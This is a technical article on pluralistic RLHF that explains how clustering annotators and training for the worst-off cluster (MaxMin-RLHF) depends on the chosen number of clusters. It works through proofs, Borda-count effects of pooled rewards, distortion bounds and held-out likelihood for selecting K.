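# Choosing the number of annotator clusters and its effect on egalitarian reward objectives

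## From annotators' comparisons to a maxmin reward objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, mainly language models, on judgments by people, called annotators, about which of two responses is better. In the standard pipeline, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarizes, developers pool all the judgments, learn a single scoring function from them, and train the model to score well on it. But annotators disagree, and a single score can't represent their disagreement. One remedy is to sort the annotators into K clusters by their preferences, learn a scoring function for each cluster, and train one model to do as well as possible for whichever cluster it serves worst. Developers have to choose K before they start this process.

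### One reward for everybody

The raw material is a list of choices. An annotator sees a prompt *x* and two responses, and marks one as better. To learn from such marks, developers assume that each response has a hidden numerical score, its reward *r*, and that the gap between two rewards governs how often a person prefers one response to the other. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

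$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction.

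A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns an estimate of *r*. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimize a loss, the negative logarithm of those probabilities. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes have the most influence on how the parameters change.

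The last stage trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy (π). It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, normally the same model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training could push the policy toward strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

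Fitting a single reward model to all annotators' comparisons gives the pooled reward, the case K = 1. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the cluster-and-maximize approach, shows that this fit converges to a mixture of the groups' choice probabilities, with each group weighted by its share of the feedback. If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer A with probability 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a policy trained on the pooled reward will favor A.

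The pooled reward is a kind of average, but it is only roughly utilitarian because it can differ from users' average reward. In the example, a probability of 0.74 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.05, whereas the population's average reward gap is 1.32. More generally, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can recover users' average reward from anonymous comparisons.

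Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what a group loses when the policy follows the pooled reward instead of the group's own. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε is the margin by which its preferences are farther from some other group's than any third group's are. The bound is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

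### Sorting annotators by their whole record

If one reward function cannot fit everybody, an obvious alternative is to use several. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the typical approach clusters annotators either by demographics or by preference patterns inferred from their choices, then fits a reward function to each cluster. The algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* clusters them by preference patterns. It requires a record of which annotator made each comparison and the number of clusters, K. It then runs as follows.

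1. Start with K reward functions.
2. For each annotator, take each reward function in turn and multiply together the Bradley–Terry probabilities that it gives to every choice the annotator made. Put the annotator in the cluster whose function has the largest product.
3. Refit each reward function by maximum likelihood, using only the comparisons of the annotators now in its cluster.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop once the result has settled.

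This is a version of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when each data point belongs to an unobserved group. EM alternates between guessing each point's group from the current model and refitting the model to those guesses.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. Reward function 1 gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and function 2 gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Function 2 predicts two of the three choices better, but the product in step 2 is 0.336 for function 1 and 0.243 for function 2, so the annotator goes to cluster 1. Step 2 assigns each annotator using all their comparisons together, so one poorly predicted choice can outweigh a couple of well predicted ones.

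Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the same idea as a single optimization problem over N annotators:

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{k} \; \sum_{j} \log P_{r_k}(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)$$

Neither reassigning annotators nor a proper refit can lower this sum, so it rises until the procedure stops, though a different starting point might have led to a better solution. Park and colleagues instead use the clusters to give each one its own policy, but the user supplies K in their method too. Their error bound contains one term that grows with K, because more clusters means less data for each, and another that grows with the disagreement left inside the clusters.

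Putting each annotator wholly into one cluster is hard assignment. The alternative is soft assignment, which splits each annotator across the clusters in proportion to how plausible each membership is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do it this way, though they train a policy for each cluster directly and skip the explicit reward function. Annotator *i*'s degree of membership in cluster *k* is

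$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

where η_k is the mixing weight, the estimated share of annotators who belong to cluster *k*. All mixing weights start at 1/K. After each round, the new η_k is the average of γ over the annotators, and in refitting cluster *k* every annotator's comparisons count with weight γ.

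Mixing weights can change which cluster an annotator more likely belongs to. With equal weights, the annotator in the example has a 58% probability of belonging to cluster 1. If cluster 1 is currently estimated to hold 30% of annotators and cluster 2 the other 70%, that probability falls to 37%. The hard-assignment algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* has no mixing weights, so it would keep the annotator in cluster 1 in both cases.

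In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013) found that hard assignment without weights favors clusters of similar size, unlike soft assignment, and tends to find clusters that overlap less. Adding weights to hard assignment removes the incentive for even sizes. Their paper is not about annotators, but its argument covers general parametric models. The algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* has the same unweighted form, so the bias toward even sizes could make it worse at finding minorities.

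Neither kind of assignment estimates K. An algorithm set to use five clusters returns five reward functions, even if the annotators fall into two groups or show no grouping at all. Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on 200 simulated annotators from three groups, with ten comparisons each. The mixing weights converged to the true shares of 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%, but K had been set to three in advance, so the simulation only showed that the method could recover the shares when given the right number of groups.

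### Training for the worst-off cluster

Clustering leaves K cluster rewards, each one the reward function learned from the comparisons of one cluster's members, and developers still want a single policy. Chakraborty and colleagues choose it by the maxmin objective:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \Big[ \min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big]$$

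The maxmin objective finds the policy whose lowest average reward across the clusters is as high as possible, after subtracting the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

The training loop follows the formula closely. In each round, developers estimate the policy's expected reward for every cluster and find the cluster with the lowest one. They then make one update to increase that cluster's reward, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the update raises cluster 2's expected reward enough that cluster 1 now has the lowest, the next update uses cluster 1's reward. The reward of a cluster that never ranks lowest is never used for an update. The formula also ignores cluster size, so a cluster of three annotators counts as much as a cluster of three hundred.

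*MPO* (2025) connects the maxmin objective to earlier work on multi-objective RLHF, which trains a policy on a weighted sum of rewards with the weights fixed in advance. The minimum of K rewards equals their smallest possible weighted average, since all the weight can go on the lowest one. Maxmin training therefore also optimizes a weighted sum, but with whichever weights give the policy the lowest score.

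Chidambaram and colleagues also focus on the worst-off cluster, but they minimize its regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best it could have had, rather than maximize its reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their objective with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Under this rule, society should aim at "maximizing the minimum utility of all individuals". Their formula, however, takes the minimum over clusters. The two minimums are guaranteed to agree only if all members of a cluster get the same utility from the policy, and how close they come to that depends on the number of clusters, K.

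### The founding experiments

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two language models that were small for the time. The first test used GPT-2 and IMDb film reviews, with simulated preferences instead of human annotators. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences of a majority (80% of the data) who wanted positive text, and a preference for the shorter text represented a minority (20%) who wanted brevity. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long-winded text, whereas maxmin training produced text that was both positive and short. Because the two preferences are compatible, a policy could satisfy both groups once the minority's preference had its own reward function.

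The second test is the more demanding one. The base model was Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each simulated annotator followed one of six instructions, arranged in three opposed pairs:

- P1: prefer a response that an elementary school student can easily understand (P1A), or one that only a PhD student in the field could understand (P1B).
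- P2: prefer a concise response (P2A), or a very informative one that leaves out no background (P2B).
- P3: prefer a friendly and funny response (P3A), or an unfriendly one (P3B).

Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Each of the three datasets therefore had 60 training users, split equally between two groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues set K to 2. After the fourth iteration every user was in the right cluster, and the results were similar on all three datasets.

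They also measured how a single reward model's accuracy changes as one group becomes rarer, by varying the ratio of P1A to P1B users in the training data. With equal numbers, the model predicted 70.4% of the P1B group's choices correctly. This fell to 48.8% at 2:1, 45.2% at 6:1 and 42.0% at 10:1, while accuracy for the majority stayed between 71.6% and 72.8%. Most of the drop occurred by 2:1, when the minority was still a third of the users but accuracy on its choices was already slightly below chance.

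GPT-4 compared each trained policy's responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts, judging by each group's preference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won. The ratios refer to policies trained on a single reward, with group A as the majority.

| Chakraborty and colleagues: training method | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
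| Maxmin, K = 2 | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

The maxmin policy has the highest win rate for group B in all three datasets, and on group A it trails the best single-reward policy by about one point at most. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly seven points, so few of the individual gaps mean much, but the consistency across datasets is evidence in the method's favor.

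The comparison is also uneven, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users for the clustering run and report no separate maxmin results for skewed data. Only the 1:1 row therefore compares like with like, and there the maxmin policy's lead for group B is 8 points on P1 but only 2 to 3 on P2 and P3. The lower rows are good evidence that a pooled reward fails small groups, but they provide little evidence about whether clustering would have found those groups at 6:1 or 10:1, where the unweighted algorithm's tendency to form evenly sized clusters should be a problem.

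The larger gap in the evidence is about how to choose K, the number of clusters. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote two instructions, built two groups from them, and asked the algorithm for two clusters. The algorithm recovered the groups perfectly, which shows that it can sort people when the right number is known and the groups want opposite things. This result cannot show how a developer would have chosen two, or how the policy would have differed with K set to three or six. Real annotators are not defined by written instructions, and there may be no true number of groups to recover.

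Even the right K does not guarantee good clusters. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested the *MaxMin-RLHF* clustering on two datasets with known numbers of groups. With four groups, it put 27.2% of the test items in the right cluster, when chance is about 25%. With twelve, it put 18.4% in the right cluster. This test is harder than the original because it assigns each ranking of responses separately instead of pooling all the data from each annotator. A single comparison contains very little information about who made it, and Li and colleagues show that it is mathematically impossible to identify a mixture of groups from isolated rankings that are too short for the number of groups. Their own method, which lengthens the rankings with extra responses from the base model, reached 70.9% with four groups and 57.1% with twelve. The original 2024 clustering probably depended heavily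 on having a long record for each annotator.

Researchers still set K in advance. Li and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter, which the user fixes before training, and for their main comparisons they set it to the number of groups they had built into the data. They list adapting K as new data arrive as an open problem. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) fixes K at three because the resulting clusters match the true groups moderately well, scoring 0.443 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. A developer with real annotators can't run this check, because it requires a list of the true groups.

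## How the cluster count changes who counts as worst off

The maxmin objective averages inside each cluster and then takes the minimum across clusters. K determines how many people share an average, and therefore how far one person's low utility can pull the minimum down. To isolate this effect, suppose that developers know every annotator's utility from every policy, that all the utilities are on one scale, and that each cluster reward equals the average utility of the cluster's members. Write *u_i*(π) for annotator *i*'s utility under policy π. A cluster *C_k* with *n_k* members then has the cluster mean utility

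$$U_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in C_k} u_i(\pi)$$

Without the drift penalty, the maxmin objective picks the policy whose lowest *U_k* is highest.

### One cluster, or one for each annotator

With K = 1 there is only one mean, so taking the minimum has no effect. The policy maximizes the average utility of the whole population, which is the utilitarian objective. Tiny gains for everybody else can then outweigh a large loss for one person. Among 1,000 annotators, a policy that takes 50 units of utility from one of them and gives each of the others 0.1 raises the average, because the gains add up to 99.9.

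With K = N every cluster has one member, so averaging has no effect and the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{i} \; u_i(\pi)$$

Setting K = N gives the egalitarian rule for individuals that Chakraborty and colleagues cite. Its weakness is the reverse of the utilitarian rule's, because a gain of 0.01 for the worst-off annotator justifies any losses for the others, so long as nobody ends up below the old minimum. It also requires a separate reward function for each annotator, learned from that person's comparisons alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* calls learning at this level of detail impractical with finite data, so it groups people into types.

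When K is between 1 and the number of annotators, a gain for one annotator can offset an equal loss for another in the same cluster, but not a loss in a different cluster. The objective has the same form as group distributionally robust optimization, which finds the decision that minimizes the highest average loss among a list of groups. The formula in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) divides each group's total loss by its number of members before comparing groups. The maxmin objective also compares averages, so it ignores cluster size unless developers add weights for it. One person's extra unit of utility therefore raises the mean of a three-person cluster 100 times as much as the mean of a 300-person cluster.

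A high cluster mean gives individual members only a little protection. Suppose a cluster has *n* members, with a mean utility of *m* and a maximum of *M*. The worst-off member must have at least *nm* − (*n* − 1)*M*, because the others have at most *M* each. With three members, a mean of 5 and a maximum of 7, this lower bound is 15 − 14 = 1. With thirty members and the same mean and maximum, it is −53, which gives no protection if utilities start at zero.

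### Splitting clusters can only lower the minimum

A refinement is a clustering obtained only by splitting existing clusters. For refinements, the effect of raising K is simple to prove.

Suppose developers split a cluster *C* with *n* members into parts *D*₁, …, *D_m* with *n*₁, …, *n_m* members. The mean of the whole is a weighted average of the means of the parts:

$$U_C(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{n} \, U_{D_j}(\pi)$$

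When developers split clusters, the mean of each old cluster is a weighted average of the means of its parts, so at least one part has a mean no higher than the old cluster's. The clusters they don't split keep their means. For any given policy, the lowest cluster mean therefore stays the same or falls.

The best attainable minimum obeys the same rule. Let *m*(π) be the lowest cluster mean under policy π, let *V* be the highest value of *m* that any policy reaches, and let π′ be the best policy for the finer clustering. Then

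$$V_{\text{fine}} = m_{\text{fine}}(\pi') \;\le\; m_{\text{coarse}}(\pi') \;\le\; V_{\text{coarse}}$$

The first inequality is the result just proved for a fixed policy. The second holds because the best policy for the coarse clustering does at least as well under that clustering as π′ does. Both inequalities still hold when the drift penalty is restored, since a given policy has the same penalty under both clusterings.

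Every clustering refines the single cluster, and giving each annotator their own cluster refines every clustering, so the best attainable minimum for any clustering lies between its values at K = N and K = 1. Training a policy for each K and keeping the one with the highest minimum therefore cannot be used to choose K, because it would always select K = 1 or a value tied with it. The minimum is highest at K = 1 because it averages over all annotators, and that average does not measure how the worst-off are doing.

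The proof can also use the result in *MPO* that the minimum of several rewards equals their smallest weighted average. When each cluster's weight is divided equally among its members, annotators in the same cluster have equal weights. With K = 1, every annotator has a weight of 1/N, while with K = N any set of weights is possible, including one that puts all the weight on a single annotator. Splitting a cluster allows new sets of weights without ruling out any old ones, so the smallest weighted average can fall but not rise.

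*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) states the corresponding fact for group distributionally robust optimization, that the worst case over all mixtures of some groups occurs at one of the groups. A merged cluster is a mixture of its parts, so it is never worse off than its worst-off part. But clustering can also make an objective more pessimistic, as in the robust optimization paper *Mean Robust Optimization* (Wang, Becker and colleagues, 2022), which clusters data points instead of people.

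### The ten-annotator example

Suppose ten annotators have the following utilities for three possible answers to a prompt.

| Annotators | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (seven people) | 10 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Pair (two people) | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Lone annotator (one person) | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Mean of all ten | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

With K = 1, the policy gives answer A, which has the highest overall mean.

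With K = 2, let the majority form one cluster and the other three people form the second. This split also has the highest likelihood of any two-cluster split if the utilities are Bradley–Terry rewards and every annotator compares every pair of answers equally often, many times. The three-person cluster has a mean utility of 2.33 for A, 5 for B and 4.5 for C. The majority's mean is higher for A and B and the same for C, so the policy gives answer B and the minimum is 5.

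With K = 3, the pair and the lone annotator have separate clusters. The lowest cluster utility is 2 for answer A, because of the pair, and 1 for answer B, because of the lone annotator. Answer C gives everyone 4.5, so it wins. Raising K to 10 doesn't change the result, because each cluster already contains only people with identical utilities.

| Clustering | Answer chosen | Lowest cluster mean | Mean of all ten | Worst-off annotator's utility |
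|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | A | 7.7 | 7.7 | 2 |
| K = 2 (7, 3) | B | 5 | 5.7 | 1 |
| K = 3 (7, 2, 1) | C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| K = 10 | C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A language model can also answer at random, giving A to some users and B to others. A cluster's utility from such a mixture is an average of its utilities for the answers, so it cannot exceed its utility for its favorite answer. The three-person cluster can never get more than 5, and the lone annotator never more than 4.5, so no mixture can beat the minimums in the table for these four clusterings.

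### Why K alone does not determine who is protected

As K rises from 1 to 3, the lowest cluster mean falls from 7.7 to 5 to 4.5, as the refinement result implies, but the worst-off annotator's utility falls from 2 to 1 and then rises to 4.5. Under A, the two members of the pair are tied for worst off. Under B, the worst off is the lone annotator, whose utility drops from 3 to 1.

The lone annotator prefers A to B, as the majority does, and so benefits from the majority's influence when K = 1. With K = 2, that influence passes to the three-person cluster, where the pair outnumber the lone annotator and strongly prefer B. The cluster's mean utility is 5, with the pair at 7 each and the lone annotator at 1. A developer who went from one cluster to two to protect minorities would protect the pair but leave the lone annotator worse off than with no clustering. Setting K = N guarantees that the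 lowest utility among annotators is as high as any policy can make it. For smaller K, changing the number of clusters can raise or lower the worst-off annotator's utility.

Some increases in K have no effect. Suppose developers split the majority into clusters of four and three and leave the other three people together. K is now 3, but both majority clusters have the same means as the undivided majority, so the policy still gives answer B with a minimum of 5. It would still give B if they split the majority into seven clusters of one, making K = 8. But if they used only two clusters and gave the lone annotator one of them, the policy would give C. The lone annotator's protection therefore depends on whether they share a cluster with people who want something else. This matters in practice because hard assignment without mixing weights tends toward clusters of similar size, so extra clusters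 could easily go to dividing the majority.

The minimum can also rise with K if the new clustering is not a refinement of the old one. Suppose developers form three clusters: six of the majority with the lone annotator, the seventh majority member alone, and the pair. The mixed cluster has a mean of 9 for A, 5.29 for B and 4.5 for C. The other two clusters have means of 6 and 7 for B, so B's minimum rises from 5 under the two-cluster split to 5.29. This doesn't contradict the refinement result, because the lone annotator has moved from one old cluster into another, so the new clustering is not a refinement.

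Randomizing does help here. If the policy gives A about 20% of the time and B about 80%, the mixed cluster and the pair each average 6.02. The lone annotator still gets only about 1.4 from this mixture, and 1 if the policy always gives B. The lowest cluster average has risen because the lone annotator's low utility is now averaged with six high ones instead of two.

This kind of change is likely when developers run a clustering algorithm separately for each K. Expectation-maximization reassigns all the annotators in every run, so the clusters for K = 3 need not fall inside those for K = 2. Hierarchical clustering guarantees refinements because it builds coarser clusterings by merging finer ones. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting real sweeps over K. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains policies by a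 different method, the disparity between clusters fell and rose repeatedly as K went from 1 to 50.

### Why one cluster is only roughly utilitarian

So far the rewards have been true average utilities. In practice, developers learn rewards from comparisons, and even with unlimited comparisons, the pooled reward can rank responses differently from mean utility.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a simple case with two types of annotator. Suppose that switching from one response to another would give 70% of annotators one more unit of utility and cost the other 30% three units. The mean change is

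$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2$$

so a utilitarian would not switch. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a random annotator chooses the new response is

$$0.7 \, \sigma(1) + 0.3 \, \sigma(-3) \approx 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 \approx 0.53$$

The pooled reward must reproduce this probability, so it scores the new response about 0.1 higher. A policy trained on the pooled reward would move toward a response that lowers average utility.

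The error arises because the logistic function flattens out. An annotator who would lose three units chooses the new response about 5% of the time, and one who would lose a hundred units almost never does. Replacing the first kind of annotator with the second would lower the pooled probability only from 0.53 to 0.51, while the mean change would fall from −0.2 to −29.3. The exact conditions that Aouad and colleagues derive imply that, with a loss of three units, the pooled reward has the wrong sign when between about 66% and 75% of annotators gain. With a loss of thirty units, the range is about 68% to 97%.

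Clustering with K = 2 would avoid the mistake in this case. The new response changes one cluster's utility by +1 and the other's by −3, so the maxmin policy keeps the old response, as a utilitarian would. But this agreement depends on the cluster sizes. If 90% of annotators gained and 10% lost, the mean change would be +0.6, so a utilitarian would switch, while the maxmin policy would still keep the old response. Starting from a learned pooled reward, raising K can therefore raise or lower average utility.

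Aouad and colleagues also show that when utilities are linear in a response's features and the differences between responses are normally distributed, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who picks a response 73% of the time has a choice variance of 0.197, compared with about 0.045 for someone who picks it 95% of the time. People with strong preferences choose more consistently and so get less weight, whereas a utilitarian average would count their stronger preferences in full.

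#### Pooled rewards and Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled reward follows a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that annotators prefer a response to another one from the same set:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

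*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof for the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. At the best fit, changing the score of *y* slightly must not improve the likelihood. Setting that derivative to zero gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

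In the ten-annotator example, Borda count and mean utility both rank A first, B second and C third. If the utilities are Bradley–Terry rewards, the average probability of beating one of the other two answers is 75% for A, 49% for B and 25% for C, and the mean utilities are 7.7, 5.7 and 4.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more general condition for agreement. If annotators' deviations from the population's mean utility for each response are independent across responses and follow the same distribution, the pooled reward ranks responses in the same order as mean utility, except for some unusual distributions.

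The counterexample is a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Information about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, is a small nuisance to the high-income majority and very valuable to the low-income minority. Showing this information gives higher mean utility, but most users prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to show less of it. The condition fails because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of response.

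Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain the difference in terms of ranks. If each annotator always chooses the response with the higher utility, Borda count replaces that person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in their own ranking of all responses. A person's top response gets the same percentile whether they slightly prefer it to the rest or desperately need it, so the strength of the preference is lost. They note that this could be an advantage in some settings, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

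The departure from utilitarianism does not always favor a majority. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes three equally common types of reader with these utilities for a summary:

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

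Mean utility ranks the medium summary last, but Borda count narrowly ranks it first, because a random reader prefers it to either alternative with probability 0.503. The maxmin objective with one cluster for each type also ranks the medium summary first, because only that summary gives all three types more than zero utility. So in this case a pooled reward, which is supposed to be the utilitarian end of the scale, gives the same answer as the egalitarian objective.

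Unlike mean utility, Borda count also depends on which responses the developers included. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two types of user compare three responses. Raising the third response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the pooled ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Real reward models are also less flexible than the proof assumes, because one set of parameters has to score every response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a result for reward models that are linear in a response's features. Such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, because fitting all the other comparisons as well as possible requires that order.

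#### How large the gap can be

The usual measure of the gap is distortion, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines as the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the policy achieves half the best attainable average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable when annotators only make comparisons. Put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *s* measure how sharply choices depend on them, so that an annotator chooses the better of two responses with probability σ(*s* × the difference in utility). Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that with one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

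$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{e^s + 1}{e^s - 1}$$

for every possible population. At *s* = 1, where even the largest possible difference in utility produces a choice probability of only 73%, this is 1.08, so a policy can secure about 92% of the best average. At *s* = 5, where the largest difference produces a probability of 99%, it is 2.53, and the guarantee falls to about 39%. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they contain less information about how strongly people feel.

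The pooled reward does worse than this limit. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, its worst-case distortion without the drift penalty grows at least in proportion to *s* and at most in proportion to *s*². The lower bound is about twice the unavoidable rate. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reexamine the exponential result for RLHF with clipped rewards. They focus on the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the model would have produced before training, and describe RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner".

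These are worst cases, and typical errors are probably much smaller. Aouad and colleagues simulated a population with digital twins, which are personas calibrated to real people. The standard pooled reward and mean utility ranked two responses differently in 11.6% of cases, which rose to 18.2% when they increased the variation among the personas. On this evidence, "roughly utilitarian" is a fair description of K = 1, although a population like the one in the Pell Grant example could still fare badly.

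The same gap can occur inside any cluster whose members disagree. In the ten-annotator example with K = 2, the three-person cluster's mean utility is 0.5 higher for B than for C, and 2.67 higher for B than for A. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to their choices, with every pair compared equally often, would give differences of only about 0.1 and 1.4. The reward ranks A, B and C correctly but understates the cluster's average loss from getting A instead of B.

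Splitting the cluster removes this error. The pair have identical utilities, so one reward can match both exactly, and the lone annotator's reward is fitted only to that annotator's choices. Raising K can therefore make the cluster rewards more accurate, as well as change whose utility the minimum depends on, if each smaller cluster still has enough comparisons to learn from.

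## Choosing the count by held-out likelihood

To check whether smaller clusters still have enough data, developers can fit the model to part of the preference data and calculate how probable it makes the rest. This is the held-out likelihood, and the usual statistical advice is to choose the K that maximizes it. The likelihood of the training data isn't suitable for choosing K, because the best training fit never gets worse as K rises. A model with K + 1 clusters can always reproduce the best solution for K and use the extra cluster to fit noise.

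Log-likelihoods here use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. A gain of 1 nat means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the model.

### Predicting seen and unseen annotators

Developers can hold out some comparisons from every annotator or all comparisons from some annotators. Suppose training has produced choice probabilities *P_k* and a mixing weight *η_k* for each cluster *k*.

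In the seen-annotator version, all N annotators appear in the training data and the model predicts their remaining comparisons:

$$L_{\text{seen}}(K) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{i,k} \prod_{j \,\in\, \text{test}_i} P_k(\text{choice } j)$$

Here γ is the annotator's degree of membership in each cluster, which comes from the soft-assignment formula applied to their training comparisons.

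In the unseen-annotator version, a set *T* of people contributes nothing to training, and the model predicts everything they chose:

$$L_{\text{unseen}}(K) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j} P_k(\text{choice } j)$$

Because there is no record of these people, the mixing weights replace γ. Developers who use the hard-assignment algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF* would have to add such weights, for example each cluster's share of the training annotators.

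Both formulas multiply the probabilities of a person's choices within each cluster before averaging over clusters. Suppose two equally large clusters choose the shorter response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that a new annotator chooses the shorter response in two comparisons is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. Averaging over clusters separately for each comparison would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it ignores that one person made both choices.

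In the seen-annotator version, any K scores well if it describes the current annotators well, including tastes that nobody else shares. The unseen-annotator version gives higher scores when the clusters recur among new people in about the proportions that the mixing weights predict. In both, annotators with more comparisons count for more, unless developers divide each person's log-likelihood by their number of comparisons.

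### Why the two versions can select different values of K

When the model has no record of an annotator, a small cluster starts with a low probability of being theirs. Suppose developers start with one cluster and split off 2% of the annotators, which barely changes the reward for the rest. Let a member's choices be *e^g* times as probable under the new cluster's reward as under the old one. If the training data have already established who belongs to the new cluster, the member's log-likelihood rises by *g*. For an unseen member, it rises by only

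$$\log(0.98 + 0.02\,e^{g})$$

When *g* is 2, this is 0.12 nats. An unseen member gains 2 nats only if *g* reaches about 5.8. Each annotator outside the cluster can lose up to 0.02 nats, because the weight on their own cluster has dropped to 0.98. Since *g* grows with the number of comparisons, the two versions differ most on small clusters when annotators have made few comparisons.

In the ten-annotator example, going from K = 2 to K = 3 separates the lone annotator from the pair of annotators. If the rewards fit perfectly and everyone compares each pair of answers equally often, this improves predictions by about 0.57 nats per comparison for the lone annotator and 0.21 for each member of the pair. The seen-annotator version includes both gains. In the unseen-annotator version, holding out the lone annotator leaves nobody from whom to learn their reward, so any support for a third cluster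 has to come from the pair. Predicting unseen people can therefore never directly justify a cluster of one, so it cannot justify K = N, the clustering that protects the worst-off individual.

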